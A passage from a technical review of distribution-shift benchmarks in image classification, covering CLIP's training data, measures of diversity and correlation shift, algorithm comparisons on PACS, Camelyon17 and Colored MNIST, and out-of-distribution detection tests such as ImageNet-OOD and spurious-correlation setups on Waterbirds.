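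To support their choice of pretraining, Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods under three types of pretraining and compared each ranking with the one from training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for supervised pretraining, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. With ten methods, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of these does. The two self-supervised (MoCo) rankings may well be closer than the supervised one to the ranking from scratch, but the evidence is weak.

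### Training CLIP without sketches or paintings

Models trained on pictures from the web raise the same problem on a larger scale. CLIP, the network trained on pictures and captions that did well on Camelyon17, also recognises sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. This could be because it learned features from photographs that carry over to other styles, or because it saw enough sketches and paintings during training.

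Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated these explanations by controlling CLIP's training data. They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates to leave about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand, then trained classifiers to recognise natural images and renditions. They set the thresholds strictly enough that 98% of the validation images accepted as either type were classified correctly. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and excluded the many images that the classifiers could not confidently place. The set of renditions is about 27 times the size of DomainNet.

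They then trained the same CLIP network from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The next table gives each resulting model's accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The natural average covers DomainNet's photographs and four ImageNet-based sets, and the rendition average covers DomainNet's other five domains and two ImageNet-based sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
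|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million natural images replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When its training data contained no renditions, CLIP was less than half as accurate on them as the network trained on a random sample. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, so this comparison alone does not show that renditions caused the difference. The second row is better evidence because only the content of 13 million of the images differed. The change more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

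The test is probably a little too easy for the first model. If 2% of the images accepted as natural were misclassified, its training data would still include about a million images that were not clearly natural.

An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and others seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They removed all images from CLIP's training data that closely resembled those in several test sets, and CLIP still performed well. But according to the newer paper, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. Removing a near-copy of one test sketch leaves millions of other sketches to learn the style from, so checking for duplicates can't establish that a style is new to a model.

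The effect didn't shrink as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the model trained without renditions kept scoring about 40% as high as one trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger datasets but could not test it, and models in 2026 learn from far more images.

Training on photographs did help the network recognise other styles, since its 17.8% accuracy is far above the 0.3% expected from random guessing among 345 categories. Networks trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Both explanations for CLIP's success are partly right, but exposure to the test style accounts for most of the difference between the models.

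### Broad data as a way to gain robustness

Someone who needs to sort sketches has no reason to prefer a model that has never seen one. If web data include sketches, training on them solves the problem, and in the experiment with CLIP it did so with almost no loss of accuracy on photographs. Fang and colleagues, whose work Mayilvahanan and colleagues build on, had already traced CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than to its captions, training objective or amount of data. On this view, models become robust through broad coverage, and a benchmark that excludes such coverage rules out the most effective method available.

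Yu and colleagues agree that anyone who wants the best test performance should use the strongest pretrained weights available. Their stricter rules are meant for comparing how well methods generalise from the training domains to a new one.

The disagreement matters most where broad data don't exist. Millions of sketches are available online, but Yu and colleagues point out that medical images are expensive to collect and subject to privacy rules. A hospital may also introduce a scanner whose images appear in no public dataset. A web-pretrained model's high score on DomainNet is good evidence that it will recognise clipart and sketches, but much weaker evidence that it will work on images from that scanner, because the score may depend on having seen the test style before.

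## Measuring the kind and size of shift in each benchmark

A new stain, a new drawing style and a reversal of colours are hard to compare in size or kind. Ye and colleagues proposed two numbers for such comparisons. Diversity shift measures the change due to features that occur only in the training set or only in the test set. Correlation shift measures the change due to features that occur in both sets but go with different labels in each.

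### The two definitions

They assume that some features determine the label by the same rule in the training and test sets. The formulas cover the remaining features, which don't determine the label. Let $z$ be a value of these remaining features, with density $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in test. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values that occur in only one set, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both.

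$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y \mid z)-q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either set.

In the covariate-shift version of the earlier example with red and green objects, half the objects are red in both sets, but the probability that a red object is an A falls from 68% to 32%. Colour alone therefore has a diversity shift of 0 and a correlation shift of 0.36. If $z$ is the combination of shape and colour, both shifts are 0, because only the frequencies of the combinations have changed. A feature value that becomes more or less common but keeps its relation to the label adds to neither measure.

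The diversity shift and the correlation shift also can't both be large, because their sum is at most 1. On $\mathcal{S}$ one of the densities is zero, so the diversity shift is half the total probability that the two distributions give to $\mathcal{S}$. The correlation shift is at most half the total they give to $\mathcal{T}$.

### Estimating the shifts from images

For photographs nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find them:

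1. The network learns to tell training images from test images. Its first part reduces each image to eight numbers, and its second part guesses the set from those numbers and the image's label. Every class gets equal weight in both sets, which removes label shift.
2. They fit smooth densities to the eight numbers, separately for each set and for each label within it.
3. They draw 10,000 points from the combined density. A point counts towards diversity shift if its density is below $10^{-12}$ in either set, and towards correlation shift if it is above $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in both.
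4. They approximate the two integrals by averaging over these points, and use Bayes' rule to get $p(y \mid z)$ from the densities for each label.

They tested the procedure on Colored MNIST with a single training domain, in which colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases, and varied that rate in the test domain. The correct answers are easy to calculate if a quarter of the labels are flipped, as in the original dataset. The table lists them for colour alone, and for colour together with the digit's class (low or high).

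| Disagreement in the test domain | Calculated, colour alone | Calculated, colour and digit | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The estimates closely match the values for colour and digit together. The procedure therefore works well here, although it measures something slightly different from the definition, which covers colour alone. Ye and colleagues argue that features such as digit shape don't affect the estimate because their relation to the label is stable. That is true of shape by itself but not of shape combined with colour.

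The estimated diversity shift was zero in all five rows, as it should be. Colouring the test digits blue, a colour absent from training, raised it to 0.93. Two general measures of the distance between distributions barely changed as the correlation varied.

### How much the network matters

The measured correlation shift depends on which features the network learns. In another test on Colored MNIST, the average shift was 0.79 with the smallest network and 0.66 with the largest simple network. Assuming the disagreement rates were again 10% and 90%, these values would be expected if the small network had learned only colour and the large one had learned both colour and digit. With EfficientNet, a different type of network, the shift was 0.90 after the longest training, higher than either calculated value.

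Ye and colleagues conclude that the choice of network makes no significant difference. They report a p-value of 0.66 for the comparison between the smallest network and a ResNet-18. This value comes from pooling the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero. The correlation estimates alone average 0.79 and 0.64, a difference of about six times its standard error.

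### Estimates for the benchmarks

There are two versions of the published estimates. After publishing the paper, Ye and colleagues reworked their code and calibrated the two density thresholds for each dataset so that both estimates are close to 0 when training and test data come from the same distribution.

| Dataset | Diversity, paper | Correlation, paper | Diversity, later code | Correlation, later code |
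|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.03 |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS version) | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.19 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.11 ± 0.02 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.03 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.05 |

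In both the paper and the later revision, Colored MNIST has only correlation shift, Camelyon17 has almost only diversity shift, and DomainNet has mostly diversity shift. The paper's figure for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a very large error, so the revised figure is more useful. The revision changes the conclusion for OfficeHome, whose correlation and diversity shifts are now about equal.

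A diversity shift near 1 on Camelyon17 means that the network found features whose values at the test hospital hardly ever occur at the training hospitals. Stain colour alone could produce this result. Some other feature could still have a different relation to the label at the test hospital, even though the correlation shift is zero. Correlation shift is measured only on feature values that occur in both the training and test sets, and there are almost none once stain colour separates the hospitals.

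The DomainNet figures are averages over the six held-out styles, so they don't show how much further quick drawings are from the other styles than clipart is. They also depend on a density for each of the 345 categories, some of which have very few images in a given style.

Ye and colleagues did not measure Waterbirds, but the formula can be applied to its backgrounds. With the two classes weighted equally, the probability that a picture with water shows a waterbird falls from 95% in training to 50% in the test set. This gives a correlation shift of 0.45 and no diversity shift.

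An estimate from images would probably be lower. CelebA is a close comparison. In the version in the table, the label is hair colour, and gender matches it in 94% of training images and 50% of test images. Gender alone would give a correlation shift of 0.44, but the estimates are 0.29 and 0.19. If the eight numbers also predicted hair colour perfectly, the label probabilities would be the same in both sets and the correlation shift would be zero. The estimates therefore depend on how much the network learns about both the label and the shortcut.

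### The size of a shift and its difficulty

A large shift is not necessarily hard to handle, as Ye and colleagues point out. In their experiments, ERM scored 94.7% on Camelyon17, where the diversity shift is close to its maximum, and 63.3% on OfficeHome, where it is small. Neither measure of shift accounts for the number of categories, which is 65 in OfficeHome and two in Camelyon17.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found similar cases in tables of numerical data. For 40 datasets, they removed connected regions of the input space from the training data and tested models on those regions. They searched for regions where prediction would be hard, yet both models they compared explained more than half the variance on 12 of the datasets.

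Reweighting the classes also removes a possible cause of errors. In DomainNet, for example, it keeps differences in category frequency between styles from affecting either number.

Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the shift first and then choosing a suitable algorithm. This would be difficult in practice because the estimate requires labelled test data. The method as described uses as many test examples as training examples, and anyone with that much labelled test data could train on it directly.

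### Sixteen algorithms on two groups of datasets

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 other algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift, to find out whether the kind of shift determines which algorithm works. The diversity-shift datasets include Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different cameras. The correlation-shift datasets include NICO, in which animals and vehicles appear in different surroundings, such as snow or grass. They measured the shift in DomainNet but did not use that dataset in this comparison.

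An algorithm gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was higher than ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, and lost a point for each where it was lower by more than that. The table gives accuracy in percent for ERM and six of the other algorithms, with the total points for each group.

| Algorithm | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Points | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Points |
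|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
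| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |

VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains, and RSC suppresses the features the network relies on most. MMD makes feature distributions similar across domains, and SagNet makes the network less sensitive to style.

No algorithm scored above ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet scored above it only under diversity shift, and VREx and Group DRO only under correlation shift. IRM had the highest accuracy on Colored MNIST, twice ERM's. Its lead over ERM on NICO was within ERM's standard error, and it did worse than ERM on CelebA.

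The evidence for dividing the algorithms into two types is weak. Under correlation shift, VREx and Group DRO each gained only one point, on Colored MNIST. Only RSC, which supposedly suits diversity shift, gained a point on either CelebA or NICO. The scoring also doesn't account for the size of a difference. MMD gained three points for leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points and lost one for a deficit of 4.3, so it finished two points above ERM although its average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower.

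The groups also differ in model selection. Ye and colleagues chose models for Colored MNIST and CelebA by their accuracy in the test domain, but used training-domain data for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. IRM might have scored far lower on Colored MNIST without access to the test domain, as it did in the comparison described earlier.

Results on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet that looks almost the same as the original, also support the distinction. ImageNet-V2 has a correlation shift of 0.49 and almost no diversity shift, according to the paper's estimates. ERM scored 32.4% on it, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%, so CORAL, SagNet and RSC ranked in the reverse of their order under diversity shift. But the later code gives a correlation shift of only 0.24, and ImageNet-V2 has just ten images per class from which to estimate it.

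Rankings also change between datasets in more recent work. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested ERM and eight specialised methods on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. One of the best methods for recognising actions in kitchens came last at diagnosing faults in motors, slightly behind ERM. The study did not measure the shifts, so the change in ranking may or may not be due to the kind of shift.

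### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

Zhang, He and colleagues, who built a large set of photographs called *NICO++* (2022), separate changes in the images from changes in how people label them. Their measure of covariate shift depends only on the images. For a sufficiently flexible class of models and a loss between 0 and 1, it equals

$$M_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\int |p_{\text{train}}(x)-p_{\text{test}}(x)|\,dx$$

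Unlike the measures of Ye and colleagues, this one includes changes in the frequency of images that occur in both sets.

Zhang and colleagues measure concept shift as the probability that the labelling rules of the training and test domains disagree on an image. This probability can be calculated over images from either domain, and they report both the smaller and the larger value. The table compares their results with the estimates from the later code of Ye and colleagues.

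| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| PACS | 0.33 | 0.43 to 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| NICO++ | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.19 | – | – |

PACS has hardly any correlation shift, but Zhang and colleagues report that it has a large concept shift. A real disagreement about roughly half the labels is implausible, because PACS has only seven categories and people use the word "giraffe" the same way for cartoons and photographs.

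This is probably because *NICO++* estimates the labelling rules with two models, one trained on the training domain and the other on the test domain. If the first model has seen only photographs, it will misclassify many cartoons, and each error counts as a disagreement between the rules. The estimated concept shift therefore includes ordinary failure to generalise.

This matters for a theorem about the best achievable accuracy. If $\varepsilon$ is a model's error relative to the labelling rule in each domain, then

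$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}} \ge M_{\text{concept}}^{\max} - M_{\text{cov}} - \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$$

For DomainNet, this would mean an error of at least 31% for any model that fits the training domain perfectly. Zhang and colleagues say that algorithms cannot remove this part of the error, and conclude that a good benchmark needs small concept shift and large covariate shift. The theorem holds for the true labelling rules, but when the rules are estimated, the limit may only reflect what a model failed to learn from its training data.

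In Colored MNIST, the labelling rule itself changes between training and test. For every combination of digit and colour, the more likely label in training is the less likely one in the test domain. If each domain's rule gives the more likely label, the two rules always disagree, and the concept shift is 1, the maximum. A model can do well in the test domain only if it doesn't follow the best rule for the training data.

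*ODP-Bench* (2025) uses these estimates to explain one of its results. It compares ten methods for predicting how well models will do on new data. Almost all ranked models accurately on NICO++, despite its varied backgrounds, and the paper suggests this may be because most of the shift there is covariate shift.

### Shifts defined by labelled attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating features from images by starting from known attributes, such as shape, colour or hospital. One attribute is the label. They assume that the images for each combination of attributes stay the same between training and test, and that only the frequencies of the combinations change. They define three shifts relative to a test set in which all combinations are equally common:

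- in a spurious correlation, two attributes are related in training but independent in the test set;
- in low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training;
- in unseen data shift, some values never occur in training, although at least two others do.

Spurious correlation and unseen data shift resemble correlation shift and diversity shift, respectively. Low-data drift has no counterpart in Ye and colleagues' definitions, because a value that is rare in training but keeps its relation to the label adds to neither correlation shift nor diversity shift. Rare values can still cause many errors, since a model has few examples to learn from.

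Waterbirds has a spurious correlation, while Camelyon17 and DomainNet have unseen data shift. The satellite images in WILDS combine unseen years with regions that are rare in training. Colored MNIST fits these categories less well because colour and label are still related in its test domain, but in the opposite direction.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. No method was best on every dataset and shift. Under spurious correlation, the best method on average was training a network to change an image's unwanted attribute, such as its colour, and adding the altered images to the training data. Under low-data drift, the best on average was pretraining on ImageNet.

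Wiles and colleagues conclude that there has been progress over ERM, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The disagreement is partly due to their different baselines. Wiles and colleagues count pretraining and standard augmentation as improvements on a plain ResNet, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz already included both in their ERM networks.

Later studies also create shifts of known size. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) adds coloured squares to images to control the correlation. To create diversity shift, it reserves some subclasses, such as sunflowers and tulips, for the test set. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues and studies the effects of several occurring together.

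*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) measures shift from the labels and attributes of the training data, assuming that the test set has equal numbers of examples from every group. Its three measures are the share of examples in which label and attribute match, the balance of the labels, and the balance of the attribute. A value of 0.5 means no shift.

The shift in Waterbirds is easy to measure from its labels. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images, 77% of the birds are landbirds, and 74% of the backgrounds are land. Together with the spurious correlation, these two imbalances make waterbirds on land especially rare. Landbirds also make up 78% of the test set, so the label imbalance is not a shift, but it matters for worst-group accuracy. Such figures require labels for the attribute, so they can't reveal a shift in a feature that nobody has annotated.

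## New categories: how semantic shift is tested

Under semantic shift, the test data contain categories absent from training. A classifier trained on Waterbirds, for example, can only label a photograph of a boat as a waterbird or a landbird, and both labels are wrong however good its features are. The useful response is to flag the image for a person to look at, so the task becomes detecting images from new categories.

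Most detectors use a trained classifier to score each image and flag the image if its score is below a threshold. The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the probability the classifier gives to its chosen label. Some detectors instead use the network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities. Feature-based detectors measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images.

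### Measuring detection

The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). For every threshold, the curve plots the share of known images that the detector accepts against the share of new-category images that it wrongly accepts. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image has a higher score than a randomly chosen new-category image.

Suppose three pictures of birds score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two pictures of boats score 0.70 and 0.50. The bird has the higher score in five of the six possible bird-boat pairs, all except the bird at 0.60 and the boat at 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a result below 50% means that the detector tends to score new images higher than known ones.

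Some papers also report the false positive rate at 95%. This is the share of new-category images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images, so lower is better.

Neither measure depends on how common new categories are, but a detector's practical value does. If 10 images in 1,000 show a new category, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images will flag about 50 known images and at most 10 new ones, so at least five in six flags will be false alarms.

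### Ignoring style but noticing category

A model trained on photographs of dogs and horses should recognise a sketch of a dog, but it should flag a photograph of a giraffe as a new category. A detector that reacts to any unfamiliar image will wrongly flag the sketch. Many tests can't reveal this error because all their images of known categories resemble the training images. If the images of new categories also come from a different source, sensitivity to style will raise the score.

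Zhang and colleagues included a harder test, full-spectrum detection, in OpenOOD v1.5. In the ordinary test, the known images are photographs from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K. The full-spectrum test adds images of the same categories with blur, noise and other corruptions, as well as renditions in other styles and photographs from ImageNet-V2. Both tests use the same new categories, so any change in AUROC comes from the added known images.

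For the harder group of new categories, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. The last column below gives the AUROC for the added images alone. This can be calculated because AUROC is an average over pairs of images, and the known side has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 added ones.

| Detector | Ordinary test | Full-spectrum test | Added images alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
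| MSP | 76.0% | 60.8% | 47% |
| SHE, which compares features with a stored template for each class | 73.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
| GradNorm, which uses gradients | 73.0% | 62.7% | 53% |
| MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of categories | 72.9% | 66.2% | 60% |

MSP was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing known objects in an unfamiliar style from new objects. Of the four detectors, MOS scored lowest on the ordinary test and highest on the full-spectrum test, so relying on the ordinary test can lead to choosing the wrong detector.

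Whether flagging the added images is a mistake depends on the purpose. The classifier's accuracy on known categories was 76.2% in the ordinary test and 54.4% in the full-spectrum test, which implies an accuracy of only about 35% on the added images. Flagging most of them would therefore suit someone who wants to avoid wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues reply that a person would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that a system that declines to answer on such images gives up its ability to generalise.

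Under their formal definition, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Sketches of dogs meet that condition when the training data are all photographs, yet they count as in-distribution in the full-spectrum test.

### ImageNet-OOD

A test that measures only the response to new categories needs images that resemble the training images in every other respect. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a test set for models trained on ImageNet-1K. They took the new categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, so the same procedure produced both sets of images. They then removed every category that was a parent or a subtype of a known one, spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six hours checking for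 mislabelled images. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories.

They tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table shows the average AUROC, in percent, for some of the detectors. OpenImage-O is an older set of new categories from a different source. In the last two columns, the known images are sketches of ImageNet categories instead of photographs.

| Detector | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | The same, counting errors as images to flag |
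|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 76.8 |
| Max-Logit (highest raw output) | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 72.6 |
| ViM (outputs and features) | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 64.7 |
| ASH-B (simplified features) | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 70.4 |
| KNN (distance to nearby training images) | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 47.2 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B was 5.5 points ahead of MSP, but on ImageNet-OOD it was slightly behind. Much of its apparent ability to recognise new categories may therefore have been sensitivity to the change of image source. When the known categories were shown as sketches, all nine detectors scored below 50%, and MSP did best. The more elaborate methods reacted more strongly to style.

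The last column measures failure detection, in which the detector should accept only images that the classifier gets right. Misclassified sketches now count as images to flag, and MSP's score rises from 46.4% to 76.8%. Many of the sketches it was previously penalised for flagging were ones the classifier got wrong. MSP had the highest score on every failure-detection test in the paper. Max-Logit's small lead on the photographs came from giving higher scores to misclassified ImageNet images, which is the opposite of what failure detection requires.

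Two further experiments support the claim about sensitivity to appearance. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the classifier still recognised with 98% confidence. The photograph's ViM score was higher than those of 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but only 61.6% afterwards. They also ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any category, so the AUROC should be 50%. It was close to that on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to flag blurred images and accept noisy ones, so some of their response to image quality evidently doesn't depend on training.

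### Waterbirds without the birds

A background shortcut can interfere with detection as well as classification. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in 50%, 70% or 90% of images. They tested whether a detector would reject land and water scenes containing no bird. For comparison, they also tested it on images with neither a bird nor a similar background, such as photographs of house numbers.

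| Match between bird and background in training | Empty scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

All figures are false positive rates at 95%. The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the empty land scenes as landbirds, so the background influenced their answers.

The effect of the correlation itself is less certain. The rates for empty scenes had standard deviations of about 12 points over four runs, so the rise from 59.9% to 74.4% is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The evidence is clearer in a version of Colored MNIST where the known digits were 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds and the new inputs were other digits on the same colours. The detector accepted 5.4% of the new digits when colour and digit were unrelated, and 30.5% when 90% of the images of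 each known digit had one of that digit's two usual colours.

Even when bird type and background were uncorrelated in Waterbirds, the detector accepted most of the empty scenes as in-distribution. A network trained only to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds doesn't have to learn to detect whether a bird is present.

Changing the detector helped much more with house numbers than with empty scenes. At a 70% match, MSP accepted 47.5% of the house-number images, while a detector based on correlations between features accepted only 0.7%. But that detector still accepted 58.3% of the empty scenes. A near-perfect score on images from an unrelated dataset is therefore poor evidence that a detector will flag a new object in a familiar setting.

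Training for invariance made little difference when Ming and colleagues compared ERM with five other methods at the 70% match. ERM accepted 74.2% of the empty scenes, IRM 72.4% and Group DRO 70.8%, with standard deviations of 11 to 15 percentage points.

They also give a theoretical reason why an invariant classifier can fail. As in the coloured-border example, a combination of unstable features can have the same relation to the label in all the training domains. Let $b$ be the value of that combination for some background, scaled so that the classifier gives it a weight of 2. In their model, the probability of class 1 for an image with no features of either class is

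$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2b}}$$

when the classes are equally common. At $b = 1.5$ this is already 95%, although the image contains no bird. A classifier that ignored the background would give 50%, the lowest possible confidence with two classes, and MSP would flag the image.

### Features the classifier never needed

That last step assumes that a new object has none of the features that separate the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this assumption often fails. The uncertainty of a network trained to tell cats from dogs is about which of the two labels fits, not whether either does. The network might therefore confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane shares a feature that distinguishes the two animals.

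In one experiment, a feature-based detector had to find dogs using a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. This error could occur even if the network relied entirely on the animal and not on a misleading background.

They object that good results aren't guaranteed, but a network that has learned richer features could still produce them. Zhang and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a large network pretrained without labels, gave better detection than ordinary supervised training in every comparison they made.

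The best recent results on Waterbirds also use pretrained features. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 detectors on five datasets with spurious correlations. Its proposed method, SPROD, first averages the features of the training images in each class. Images that lie closer to another class's average probably have unusual backgrounds, so SPROD splits them off and computes separate averages for them. It then reassigns each training image to the nearest average within its class, recalculates the averages, and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest one. SPROD doesn't need background labels.

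| New inputs to reject | MSP | KNN | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: empty scenes | 62.3% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CelebA: bald men, for a classifier of hair colour | 46.0% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| UrbanCars: scenes without the car | 38.5% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Animals MetaCoCo: two animals held out, with similar backgrounds | 79.7% | 79.7% | 82.1% |
| Spurious ImageNet: a cue such as a bird feeder, without the object | 83.1% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

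KNN, the weakest detector on ImageNet-OOD, scores almost perfectly on the Waterbirds test. An empty scene lacks the pasted bird and its cut-out edges, which may make it easier to detect than a real boat on the same water. Detecting the held-out animals is closer to the problem of finding a new category, since each image contains an object. On those images, SPROD is only 2.4 points ahead of MSP.

Zohrabi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based methods. This fits Li and colleagues' argument, because training on two labels does nothing to preserve features that don't help separate them.

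### Holding out categories from DomainNet

Researchers can use DomainNet to test generalisation to new styles and new categories at once, by holding out a style and some categories together. *Open Domain Generalization with a Single Network by Regularization Exploiting Pre-trained Features* (2023) defines this problem, called open domain generalisation, as classifying images of known categories in an unseen domain and recognising all other categories there as unknown. The training domains may contain different categories. If zebras appear only in sketches, for example, a model could learn to treat the look of a sketch as a sign of a zebra.

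*Open Domain Generalization with Domain-Augmented Meta-Learning* (2021) trains on other public datasets and tests on DomainNet, with 23 known categories and 20 unknown ones drawn at random. Because the known and unknown images both come from DomainNet, a detector can't separate them by the change of dataset alone.

DomainNet can also supply unknown categories for other benchmarks. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (2023) adds ten of its categories, such as ambulances and apples, to PACS, matching styles so that DomainNet sketches join the PACS sketches. The paper also adds elephants, giraffes and horses from PACS to the wildlife photographs of Terra Incognita. In the Terra Incognita test, a detector could succeed by distinguishing wildlife-camera photographs from other pictures, without recognising that the animal was new.

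The choice of held-out categories also affects the difficulty. *Generalizable Decision Boundaries* (2023), which uses PACS, OfficeHome and digits, sorts the categories alphabetically and holds out the last ones. This is easy to reproduce but doesn't account for how similar the categories are. DomainNet's labels overlap, so a split could make "cup" known and "mug" unknown, and a detector would then lose points for accepting pictures that fit both names.

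### New subtypes and missing species

Similar problems arise whenever a new image belongs to a subtype of a known category. A gull of a species absent from Waterbirds is still a waterbird, so the classifier should label it as one. If the task were to name the species, the same photograph would show a new category. Yang and colleagues found such errors in earlier test sets, one of which counted "pastry dough" as new although "dough" was a known category.

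The list of training labels doesn't always determine whether an image belongs to a new category. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then either a new category or an unfamiliar kind of animal. They left such cases out of ImageNet-OOD, along with visually ambiguous pairs like violins and violas. They also excluded all living things because the label hierarchy was unreliable there. For instance, it didn't list cattle under "herbivore". The resulting test set therefore provides no direct evidence about unfamiliar animals.

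A related problem arises with the wildlife cameras in iWildCam, where a species may be common at one training camera and absent from most others. When that species first appears at a new camera, the model should classify it, because only the combination of species and background is new. The model should flag a species as a new category only if no training camera recorded it. A detector that relies on the background could easily confuse the two cases, since both species are new to the camera.

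The model is also likely to assign low confidence to a known species with only ten training photographs, so MSP may flag it as new. If an ecologist checks every flagged image, this mistake takes a little time to correct and may help to find rare animals, but a system that discards flagged images will lose some of the most important sightings.

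## Whether a high score shows that a model learned invariant features

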